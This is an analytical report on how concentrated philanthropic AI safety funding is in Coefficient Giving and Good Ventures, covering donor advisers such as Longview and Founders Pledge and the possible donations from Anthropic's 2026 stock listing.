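# Recruiting new major donors to diversify AI safety funding

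## How much AI safety funding comes from one source, and why that matters

AI safety is research, policy work and training aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a system escaping its operators' control or helping someone build a biological weapon. Companies and governments pay for some of this work, but many independent research groups and think tanks depend on philanthropy. For about a decade, the largest share of that philanthropy has come from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have given most of this money on the advice of one organization, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

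People in the field have long proposed recruiting other wealthy donors. How much that would help depends partly on how concentrated the funding is. Estimates of Coefficient's share for 2026 alone range from 54% to 75%.

### The funders and their legal forms

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has no staff of its own. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. They rely on Coefficient, which they co-founded and Tuna chairs, to find and examine grants. Coefficient's grantmakers then make recommendations, which Good Ventures can decline.

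Coefficient is the field's largest grantmaker and also a donor adviser, meaning it recommends grants for other wealthy people to make. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge are donor advisers too. Donor advisers usually report "money directed", the total of all grants made on their recommendation, regardless of whose money it was. Some also run pooled funds, which several donors pay into and whose managers choose the grants.

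US law limits how Good Ventures can spend its money because it is a private foundation, a charity that one family funds and controls. Private foundations may not support or oppose candidates for office, and they owe a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying or earmark for other people's lobbying. They may still fund nonpartisan policy research and give general support to public charities that do some lobbying.

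Many large donors use a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a sponsoring charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in, cannot take the money back, and recommends grants later. A private foundation has to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year, but the holder of a donor-advised fund faces no legal deadline. *Support Us*, the donor page of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, lists two gifts from donor-advised funds in January 2025: $600,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah. Neither donor-advised funds nor foundations can pay for election campaigns. That money has to come from people giving in their own names, without a deduction, so even a foundation with unlimited funds would have to leave that part of AI policy to other donors.

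### Money, judgement and shares

"Concentration" can refer to whose money it is, whose judgement directs it, or which companies' shares it came from. The three overlap without coinciding.

Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Some of Moskovitz's money now reaches AI safety by other routes, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Tallinn had financed SFF since 2019, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey kept by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, reported that Moskovitz supplied $29.0 million of the $63.1 million in SFF's main round, or 46%. SFF's part-time recommenders assessed the applications, so this money came from an existing donor but was allocated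 on the advice of different people. When a new donor follows Coefficient's recommendations, the grantee gains another donor, but the same team has made the choice.

Staff numbers are a rough measure of how much grantmaking judgement is concentrated in one funder. Manifund attributes 75 full-time staff to Coefficient's AI safety work, including a share of its operations and communications staff, out of about 140 across all the funders it lists. That is 54%, the same as Coefficient's expected share of the funding in 2026.

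*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) put Coefficient's giving to date at $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that much of the next money will come from equity in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose systems many grantees examine. The field can therefore add hundreds of donors and still depend on the value of two companies. At least one funder has tried to avoid this dependence. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.

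### Measuring the share

Around the start of 2025, an experienced recommender in SFF's latest grant round estimated that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that groups the foundation supported often got 80% of their funding from it. Both figures are one person's estimates, and the field was much smaller then.

Manifund's table, which it last updated on November 1, 2026, is the fullest public count. The 2026 column mixes money already granted with forecasts.

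| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 ($M) | Expected 2026 ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises, and its own funds | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that seeks no donations | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled from over a dozen donors | not given | 100 |
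| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn; from 2026 also Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | The German investor Jan Beckers | not given | 10 |
| Manifund | Users of its platform | 6 | 8 |
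| Transformative AI Fund | Public donations; successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026. In a version of the table from the summer of 2026, the 2026 share was similar, at 56% of about $1.78 billion, but the expected totals for other funders were very different. Between that version and this one, Longview's fell from $350 million to $200 million, while SFF's rose from $30 million to $64 million. The higher Longview figure came from doubling half a year's growth, according to a note in the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The lower one came from a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down.

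The table does not include Founders Pledge, whose *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million from its catastrophic risks fund, too little to change any of the percentages.

The table's figures for Coefficient Giving are uncertain in both years. For 2025, Manifund added up two public grant lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from one for catastrophic risks generally. Coefficient's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives a figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Using the $351 million figure in the table lowers Coefficient's 2025 share to 69%.

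Coefficient Giving expected to move around $1 billion across AI and biosecurity in 2026. By September it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI alone, and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. But these commitments can cover more than one year of spending. The total includes more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical research group, to spend over two years, and probably a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI.

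The other rows have problems, most of which inflate the figures. Manifund warns that some money may be counted twice. For example, Coefficient granted $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants itself, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform for allocating several donors' money. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare. Astralis had raised more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million. The largest uncertain figure is for the OpenAI Foundation, which said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants but had published no list of them by November 1. Most of the apparent fall from 72% to 54% is therefore based on forecasts.

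A separate estimate, which circulated among AI safety donors in mid-2026, put the year's giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion, with $1.2 billion of it from Coefficient. That is 75%. Its author was "slightly picky" about what to count and did not itemize the exclusions, but a few changes to Manifund's table are enough to close the gap:

- Taking out the OpenAI Foundation raises Coefficient's share from 54% to 62%.
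- Raising Coefficient's own figure to $1.2 billion brings the share to 67%.
- Dropping Macroscopic and Astralis as well brings it to 75%.

The two estimates can thus agree on nearly every dollar that has reached a grantee. They differ in whether they count a planned grant from a company-linked foundation, or a ceiling that spans several causes, as AI safety funding.

None of these percentages is Good Ventures' own share. Outside donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient's overall giving in 2025. If they supplied the same share of its AI funding, Good Ventures provided about 58% of Manifund's total for that year. The outside share of AI safety funding could be quite different, but 58% is consistent with the older estimate of "more than half" and is probably a better measure of dependence on one couple than 72%.

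The imbalance can be far greater for an individual grantee. Coefficient's renewal for Epoch AI comes to nearly $23 million a year, while SFF, one of the larger independent funders, gave Epoch AI $646,000 in 2026.

### The case for more donors

Coefficient Giving has itself argued for a broader donor base in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), which begins with work that Good Ventures prefers not to fund. In 2024, Good Ventures had announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation stressed that this was its own decision, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and hoped other donors would step in.

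Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), the forum post that relayed the news, did not list the areas losing funding. In the discussion below it, one participant named wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, gene editing and digital minds (the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, added that his organization had lost funding for everything except the discussion site LessWrong. In AI policy, Coefficient gives some conservative groups as an example of a poor fit for its funding. Many think tanks outside the United States also went without it because they did not want to seem influenced by an American funder.

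Moskovitz said that each extra area used up energy, attention and political influence, which he called "more finite than capital", and that he wanted other people to share that burden. The sums were small for Good Ventures but not for the groups that lost them. The SFF recommender guessed that organizations in the closed categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as everyone else's.

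This part of the case has since weakened. According to an update to the same discussion on October 1, 2025, the day before Coefficient published its appeal, Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, case by case.

Policy groups would benefit from other funders even if Good Ventures were willing to cover their whole budgets. As Coefficient Giving observes, the source of a policy group's money affects who listens to it. A conservative group benefits from having visibly conservative funders, and a group working on European law benefits from having European ones. This argument is much weaker for technical research, because few readers of a paper on detecting deceptive models will care who paid for the computing.

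When one funder dominates, its mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient says it was slow to see that more capable AI had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and that it was still catching up in 2025. In the meantime, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a multi-donor fund that former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang started in 2023, had been paying for such work. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but Coefficient had little reason to invent a mistake of its own.

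In the 2024 discussion, Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the centralization, saying its staff had discouraged work on SFF and a similar program, Lightspeed Grants. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it. He had felt that funding was becoming more diverse when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, emerged as a second giant funder. FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving the field with one giant funder again.

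Coefficient also argues that AI safety as a whole is underfunded. It estimates that philanthropic spending on climate in 2023, about $9–15 billion, was roughly 20 times AI safety funding in 2024. That ratio implies $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, of which Coefficient's own $168 million would be 37% at most. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that one foundation supplied over half, so the comparison probably uses a broader definition of the field. The comparison is also out of date, since the same climate figures are only five to eight times Manifund's $1.85 billion for 2026. Comparing totals also doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve in either field.

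### What an outside dollar is worth

Based on these arguments, Coefficient estimates that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last and least promising grants that Good Ventures makes. Coefficient gives this estimate without showing a calculation, in a post that invites people giving $250,000 a year or more to become clients. The SFF recommender's guess of a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high gives some support to the lower half of Coefficient's range, since a donor who funds groups just below such a bar should do better than Good Ventures' marginal grant by about that factor. Both figures predate the 2026 expansion.

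Part of the multiple comes from implicit matching. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source. Suppose a grantee caps its main funder at a share *s* of the budget, and the main funder would gladly give more. If other donors give *x* dollars, the most the main funder can give is *x* × *s*/(1−*s*). Each further outside dollar therefore unlocks *s*/(1−*s*) dollars:

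- At a cap of 50%, an outside dollar unlocks $1, which is Coefficient's figure.
- At one third, it unlocks 50 cents.
- At 80%, it would unlock $4.

A strict "minority" rule puts *s* below one half, so the true match is a little under a dollar.

The same formula shows how much a heavily dependent group needs other donors. Suppose a group has a $10 million budget, with $8 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from other donors. If it caps Good Ventures' share at 50% and finds no new donors, Good Ventures can give only $2 million, and the budget falls to $4 million. To keep the full $8 million from Good Ventures, the group has to raise $8 million from other donors, four times what they give now.

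Good Ventures would have spent the unlocked dollar on something else, so the outside donor should get credit only for the extra good it does at the capped grantee. Let *a* be the good that a dollar does at that grantee, and *b* the good it would have done in Good Ventures' next-best use. At a 50% cap, each dollar from the outside donor achieves *a* directly and moves one Good Ventures dollar from *b* to *a*, for a total gain of *a* + (*a* − *b*). Crediting the donor with the whole unlocked dollar would give 2*a*. If the grantee is 20% better than the alternative, the donor's dollar does 1.4 times as much good as a marginal Good Ventures dollar, not 2.4 times. If the two are equally good, the match adds nothing to the direct effect of the gift.

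With 50% matching, an outside dollar is worth twice as much as a marginal Good Ventures dollar if the grantee is 1.5 times as good as the alternative, and five times as much if the grantee is three times as good. Gaps that large are plausible when a cap or a donor's reluctance keeps money from an excellent group, but much less plausible for a typical grantee.

The answer also depends on whether the funder soon spends the displaced dollar elsewhere. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that staff time was the main limit on its doing more, and that money a group receives today is worth more than money arriving in two years. If a dollar that one grantee turns away goes unspent because no one is available to place it, *b* is low and the naive count is closer to the truth.

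## How advisory organizations find and guide major donors

Money from other donors does the most good at groups that Good Ventures can't or won't fully fund. Most wealthy people have no way of knowing which groups those are, but donor advisers can tell them. Some advisers also try to interest people who had no plans to give to AI safety, which is slower work. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, does both.

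### From introduction to results

Longview Philanthropy finds donors partly through people who already know them. In a 2025 forum post, it asked readers to introduce anyone with a large amount of money to give, and promised to follow the introducer's wishes about how to approach the potential donor. It also hosts sessions and dinners for groups of possible donors, including one event for finance professionals in December 2024 and another for employees of a tech company in February 2025.

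Longview Philanthropy also has ties to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. The pledge's relationship lead sits on Longview's advisory board, according to Longview's *About* page, and three donors whom Longview introduced to the pledge later signed it. Those three were already Longview's donors, so the introductions may have increased their giving but didn't bring in new donors.

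The full service is for people who give more than $1 million a year and might later give much more. It usually starts with education because many of these donors are new to the subject. Staff brief them on AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons policy, depending on what they already know, and introduce them to experts and other philanthropists, sometimes at invitation-only meetings. The advisory organization has a lot of influence at this stage because it chooses which experts the donor hears first.

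Next, Longview Philanthropy's grantmakers investigate organizations and recommend grants to the donor, explaining their reasons. The donor can then pay a recommended organization directly or contribute to one of Longview's funds, according to Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Donors make the final decision on each grant unless they give through a fund, where the staff decide.

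Before a grant is paid, Longview helps with due diligence, which means checking the grantee's legal status, finances and plans. It also helps with the logistics of payment, and two of its staff work only on grants management and compliance. Afterwards, it reports to the donor on what the grants achieved. Because Longview is then judging grants it recommended, a donor who wants a second opinion has to find one elsewhere.

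All this takes many people. Longview lists nine staff on its advisory team, nearly as many as the ten who work on AI grants.

### Smaller donors and the Frontier AI Fund

In 2025 Longview added a lighter service for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It leaves out most of the education, because these donors must already accept the case for reducing AI risk. They have an introductory call with the chief executive or a grantmaker, who then matches them with top recommendations that suit their interests, country or industry. Most people who qualify would probably have given to AI safety anyway, so the service helps mainly by guiding where their money goes.

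For donors below the $100,000 threshold, Longview ran the Emerging Challenges Fund, a public fund covering AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, so one donor giving $100,000 would contribute as much as about 145 of them. Longview is now closing the fund because, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, a public fund needs sustained attention and Longview's comparative advantage is in advising major donors.

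The main product for the $100,000 group is the Frontier AI Fund, a private pooled fund that began operating in December 2024. It had raised $8.6 million when Longview announced the new service. By September 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page, the fund had raised $20 million and granted $11.1 million to 18 organizations, an average of about $617,000 each. The grants paid for research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy.

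The fund handles only part of the money that Longview Philanthropy directs. Near the end of 2025, Longview reported directing over $50 million that year to more than 50 projects. That total includes money for nuclear weapons policy, so Manifund's figure of $60 million for Longview's AI safety work in 2025 may be too high.

Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, though it will show the Frontier AI Fund's first report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. It says this privacy lets the funds back projects that are confidential, ambitious or high-variance (able to do a great deal of good but may well fail). This argument is reasonable for some grants, because a policy group may lose access to officials if opponents can attack its funders, and a fund that has to explain every failure in public will tend to choose safer projects.

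The drawback is that outsiders can't learn from Longview which 18 organizations received the $11.1 million, how much each one got, or whether the projects worked. The Emerging Challenges Fund has publicly described its grants, including six in 2025, but its last report will come out in 2026.

Without a grant list, outsiders have to judge the private funds by who runs them. In the discussion below Longview's post, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not the Digital Sentience Fund, Longview's private fund for work on digital minds. The commenter could only guess at the second fund's grants, but expected them to support research and recruitment that would do little for the long-term future. The fund's manager replied that he was aiming for a good long-term future, and that the work the commenter favored was probably among his own top priorities.

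### Founders Pledge and its members

Founders Pledge approaches people much earlier, often years before they have any money to give. It asks entrepreneurs and investors to promise part of what they personally earn when they sell their companies or shares. The minimum is 5% and the average is over 10%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, and some members promise everything. Joining is free, and Hoble writes in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that signing takes two minutes. After that, some members get deeply involved and others check in once a year.

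Founders Pledge starts giving members detailed advice when they sell their company. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with David Goldberg, September 22, 2017* (2017), the organization's co-founder described how this worked at the time. The research director interviewed the member about their ethical views, their interests and anything they would refuse to fund. Staff then prepared recommendations, drawing on their own research and that of other charity evaluators. The member received these six to eight weeks later, discussed them on a second call, and decided what to fund.

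It isn't clear that anyone could enforce the pledge that Founders Pledge members make. In January 2019 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports groups that promote effective giving, granted Founders Pledge $110,000. Longterm Wiki gives the grant's purpose as "Encourage founders and investors to sign a legally binding pledge". But the current FAQ calls the pledge "a personal commitment" and Founders Pledge an "accountability partner", and it mentions no penalty for breaking the promise. The pledge is void if the member never makes money from the shares.

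Even if the pledge were fully enforceable, it would not require members to fund AI safety, because they can satisfy it by giving to any nonprofit in the world, including one they set up themselves. Some donations for advocacy count, but gifts to candidates, parties and political action committees do not, so the pledge doesn't help fund election spending, which foundations can't fund either.

Founders Pledge's more than 2,300 members have pledged over $13.6 billion, of which $1.9 billion has gone to charity, according to its *Support our mission*. Its *Funding high-impact global change* (2026) puts the amount given at $1.7 billion, while its *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of* (2025) puts it at over $2 billion. By any of these figures, members have paid about an eighth to a seventh of what they pledged.

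Much of the remaining pledged money may never be donated. In 2017 Founders Pledge valued a pledge by multiplying the company's valuation, the member's shareholding and the percentage pledged. A founder who owned 20% of a company valued at $500 million and pledged 10% would add $10 million to the total. If the company later failed, that pledge would be worth nothing.

AI safety has received very little of the money that Founders Pledge members have paid. The organization funds this work mainly through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which granted $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025. According to the descriptions in its *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, seven of the ten dealt largely with AI. These seven projects received about $990,000, most of it for unofficial talks between experts from the United States, China and other Asian countries. The largest grant, $400,000,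 went to research on how to end a nuclear war.

In the first half of 2026, five frontier AI grants totaled about $1.16 million. Members gave $200,000 of this directly, and the fund gave the rest. The total was more than twice the 2025 rate, but the Frontier AI Fund granted nearly ten times as much in its first nine months. According to Founders Pledge, $500,000 went to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for tests of whether AI models will manipulate people. The EU's AI Office needs such tests to enforce its rules.

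The fund made small grants despite having money for larger ones. It received $8.25 million in 2025, much of it late in the year, and still had $7.46 million on December 3. Founders Pledge planned to spend most of that balance in the following quarters.

Founders Pledge does not report what share of its members choose AI, but the dollar figures give some idea. Members granted $297 million to charities in 2025, and the seven AI-related grants from its catastrophic risks fund equal about 0.3% of that. People paid $8.25 million into the fund, equal to 2.3% of the $359 million that members moved into the charitable sector that year, but the fund also covers nuclear weapons and pandemics and accepts money from non-members. The share for AI could be higher than either figure, because members can also give to AI safety groups without using the fund. Climate has drawn far more money. A single grant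 to the climate group DEPLOY/US in December 2025 was worth $23 million, more than 20 times the fund's AI-related grants for the whole year.

Founders Pledge is currently a minor source of AI safety funding, but it has access to many potential donors. If a tenth of its members' 2025 grants had gone to AI safety, that would have added about $30 million, half of what Manifund attributes to Longview that year and around 5% of Manifund's total for the field. Reaching even that level would require many members who joined for other reasons to change what they fund, and recruiting more members would not be enough.

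### Coefficient's clients and the smaller advisers

Coefficient Giving has a partnerships team that competes for the same donors. In October 2025 the team was advising over 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Coefficient Giving offers these donors a custom portfolio of grants every quarter or year, help judging opportunities, and introductions to pooled funds run by others. It has also occasionally matched outside gifts dollar for dollar to encourage grantees to find other donors.

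The number of clients has grown since then. In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that Coefficient was advising "dozens" of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. They may have granted only a small part of this money so far.

Before it changed its name, Coefficient Giving usually advised AI safety donors separately rather than creating central pooled funds, so that policy groups would have several identifiable funders. In November 2025 it reorganized its grantmaking into funds open to many donors. In global health, for example, it announced a $165 million fund in September 2026 to help poorer countries adapt to falling health aid, with money from Good Ventures, the Livelihood Impact Fund and a private donor (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

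A pooled fund saves donors time, but it weakens two of the reasons for recruiting them. Outsiders may still see a grantee paid from a Coefficient fund as a Coefficient grantee, no matter how many people contributed, and Coefficient's staff still choose the grants. An outside donor who makes a separate grant on Coefficient's advice at least gives the grantee another funder to list, and can reject a recommendation.

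Several smaller organizations offer alternatives. Donors can pay into the Astralis Foundation or the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). AISTOF also advises donors, as does the Effective Institutions Project, whose advice focuses on how governments and other powerful institutions make decisions.

### How independent the advisers are

Coefficient has paid for much of Longview's work. Its grants database from when it was called Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to Longview worth $22.3 million. Two of them, one for $4.0 million and one for $16.0 million in October 2024, were general support, which an organization can spend on salaries and other running costs.

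Longview now lists 35 staff. If each cost about $200,000 a year, the total would be about $7 million, so the October 2024 grant alone could fund Longview at its current size for more than two years.

Coefficient also sends donors to Longview's funds while seeking clients of its own, and someone who gives $300,000 a year could go to either organization. Funding a competitor makes sense if Coefficient wants more money and more opinions in the field, as it says it does. But Longview has a reason to stay on good terms with such a large funder. Even without instructions from Coefficient, Longview's staff might hesitate to recommend a group that Coefficient's staff think badly of. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

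In Longview's favor, its own grantmakers choose its grants, and Coefficient describes both Longview and AISTOF as independent of Coefficient. Longview also says it looks for projects the largest donors are unlikely to fund fully, and its record on digital minds supports this. In 2025, after Good Ventures had stopped funding the subject, Longview helped build up research on it with other donors' money, which an adviser that simply copied Coefficient's choices would probably not have done.

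Filling gaps left by a large funder does not always show independent judgement, though. Muehlhauser pointed out that groups Coefficient rates highly can still be short of money, because they want a mix of funders and money from elsewhere is scarcer. When Longview's donors support such a group, they reduce its dependence on Good Ventures, but Longview and Coefficient have still backed the same organization. A grant to a group that Coefficient has rejected is much better evidence of independent judgement. Comparing the Frontier AI Fund's 18 grantees with Coefficient's would show how often the fund makes each kind of grant, but only the fund's donors and prospective donors can see its report.

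Founders Pledge depends less on any one funder. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* calls this independence "a strategic asset" and says Founders Pledge can act where the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular people or groups. Open Philanthropy made a grant to it in 2016, and the two still work together on biosecurity, but 15 individuals and couples have made six-figure commitments to its running costs over several years. These donors include Jaan Tallinn and Eric and Wendy Schmidt, who already fund AI safety, and the investor Luke Ding, who sits on Longview's advisory board.

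## How quickly new money can arrive

Advisers usually recruit major donors one at a time, over years. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, was still directing at most about $30 million a year in 2024. A stock market listing can bring in money much faster, because it lets many people who already intend to donate sell their shares at about the same time. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began trading on November 19, 2026. By then its employees had pledged stock worth about $23 billion, more than ten times what Manifund expects the whole AI safety field to receive in 2026. Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

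### Growth through donor advisers

Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to a member of its staff. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That is an increase of $177 million in about six months, nearly three times the amount for all of 2025.

A few large gifts probably explain much of the jump. Longview's projects received about $1 million each on average in 2025. At that size, a team of ten would have had to make nearly 180 grants in half a year to reach $177 million. Larger grants are more plausible, and they usually need larger donors. Longview's target for 2026 also suggests an uneven year. If the $200 million target and the website's total count the same things, Longview had almost reached the target by June, so either it set the target before the biggest gifts came in or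 it expected much less money in the second half.

Outsiders can't check this because Longview's fund reports are private. It matters to anyone hoping to diversify the field's funding, because one very rich client is more likely to leave than fifty new donors are to all leave at once.

Coefficient Giving's money from outside donors more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, as Berger reported, while its partnerships team grew from two people to ten. That total covers all its causes. If outside donors supplied a fifth of its AI safety giving, as they did of its giving overall, they contributed about $70 million to that work in 2025.

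The largest increase in funding in 2026 has come from the field's existing main funder. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because helping to start new organizations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding old ones. But by September, its AI commitments for the year were on track to exceed those of 2025 by roughly $650 million. That increase includes some multi-year grants, but it is more than three times Longview's growth in the first half of the year. Advisers can double the money they bring in and still add fewer dollars than Good Ventures does by giving faster.

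### Anthropic's three channels

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Charity could receive stock through three channels, whose value depends on the share price.

| Channel | Value at $87.64 a share | When the shares can move | Intended causes |
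|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced | Possibly AI's effects on jobs |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $70 billion | By mid-May 2027 for most holders | Each employee chooses |
| Founders' pledges of 80% of their equity | $118 billion | Partly from about mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November | Undecided |

The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic wholly owns, already holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of Anthropic. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share.

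Independent AI safety groups may get little from this fund. Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). It has mentioned responding to AI's effects on the labor market as one possible use. The fund can support nonprofits or pay people directly, but Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving.

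Employee donations are more promising. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation program. The company adds three shares for every share longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a price of $95 per share. That average match of 2.3 to 1 implies that longer-serving employees pledged about two thirds of the stock.

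It is harder to estimate which causes employees will fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects their giving to be heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good per dollar. The movement's main causes include AI safety, global health and animal welfare. Some money from AI company staff is already going to global health. *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* was written by an adviser who was helping to allocate at least $10 million to global health over several years, after donors at leading AI companies had begun sending large gifts through him.

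The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain channel. Anthropic's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. They could use private foundations or donor-advised funds (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Each founder can give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes, so the wish to keep control, a common reason for founders to hold on to stock, need not stop them from giving.

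In a January 2026 essay, chief executive Dario Amodei tied the pledge to the danger of extreme wealth concentration, so some of this money may go toward reducing inequality. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

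### From pledged stock to AI safety grants

The best-known forecast of the new money is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) by Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. She estimated in May that AI companies would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that a year, it would amount to $37 billion. The upper end of her range is $100 billion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*.

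Neither number is a forecast for AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's stake accounted for about $220 billion, nearly 60% of Ransohoff's asset total, and the foundation also funds medical research and community programs.

A rough calculation for Anthropic's employees gives a more useful figure. At the November 23 price, their pledges and matches are worth about $70 billion. The author of the mid-2026 estimate that gave Coefficient 75% of AI safety funding also made some quick guesses about Anthropic's staff. He guessed that they had pledged 65% of their stock, and that 14% of their stock would go to good AI safety work. That is 14 parts in 65, or about a fifth of the pledges. If the same fraction applies to the matching shares and donors pay out 10% a year, the result is

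$70 billion × 14/65 × 10% ≈ $1.5 billion a year.

That would add about 80% to Manifund's total for 2026. The calculation multiplies three numbers, so an error in any of them changes the result proportionally.

| Assumption changed | AI safety money per year |
|---|---|
| None | $1.5 billion |
| Share price halves | $750 million |
| 5% of the money goes to AI safety | $350 million |
| Donors pay out 1.5% a year | $230 million |
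| Donors pay out 25% a year | $3.8 billion |
| Price halves, 5% goes to AI safety and 1.5% is the yearly payout | $26 million |

The 14 in 65 is the weakest input. The author warned readers not to defer to his guesses, and "good" reflects his own view of which AI safety work is worth funding. His other numbers also differ substantially from TechCrunch's. He guessed that staff owned 24% of the company. A pledge of 65% of that would be worth about $230 billion at the November price, three times TechCrunch's estimate for pledges and matches combined. Applying his 14% to the whole 24% stake gives about $50 billion for AI safety, or $5 billion a year. TechCrunch's lower total is the better starting point because it came from the listing documents.

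The share price could also fall when the lockups end. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that billions of locked-up shares could depress the share price over the following year. The person who guessed 14% advised shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they could, because AI safety donors already depend too heavily on Anthropic. If many holders do that at once, the first sellers will get the best price.

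### Will the donors give quickly?

Many people expect AI donors to give unusually quickly, because someone who thinks AI will transform the world within a few years has little reason to save money for 2040. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks the sense of both "extreme peril" and great promise should make these donors act with more urgency than earlier ones. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, also expects younger AI workers to give quickly. Daffy works with Anthropic, so Nash probably knows some of these donors, but he also has a business interest in their giving.

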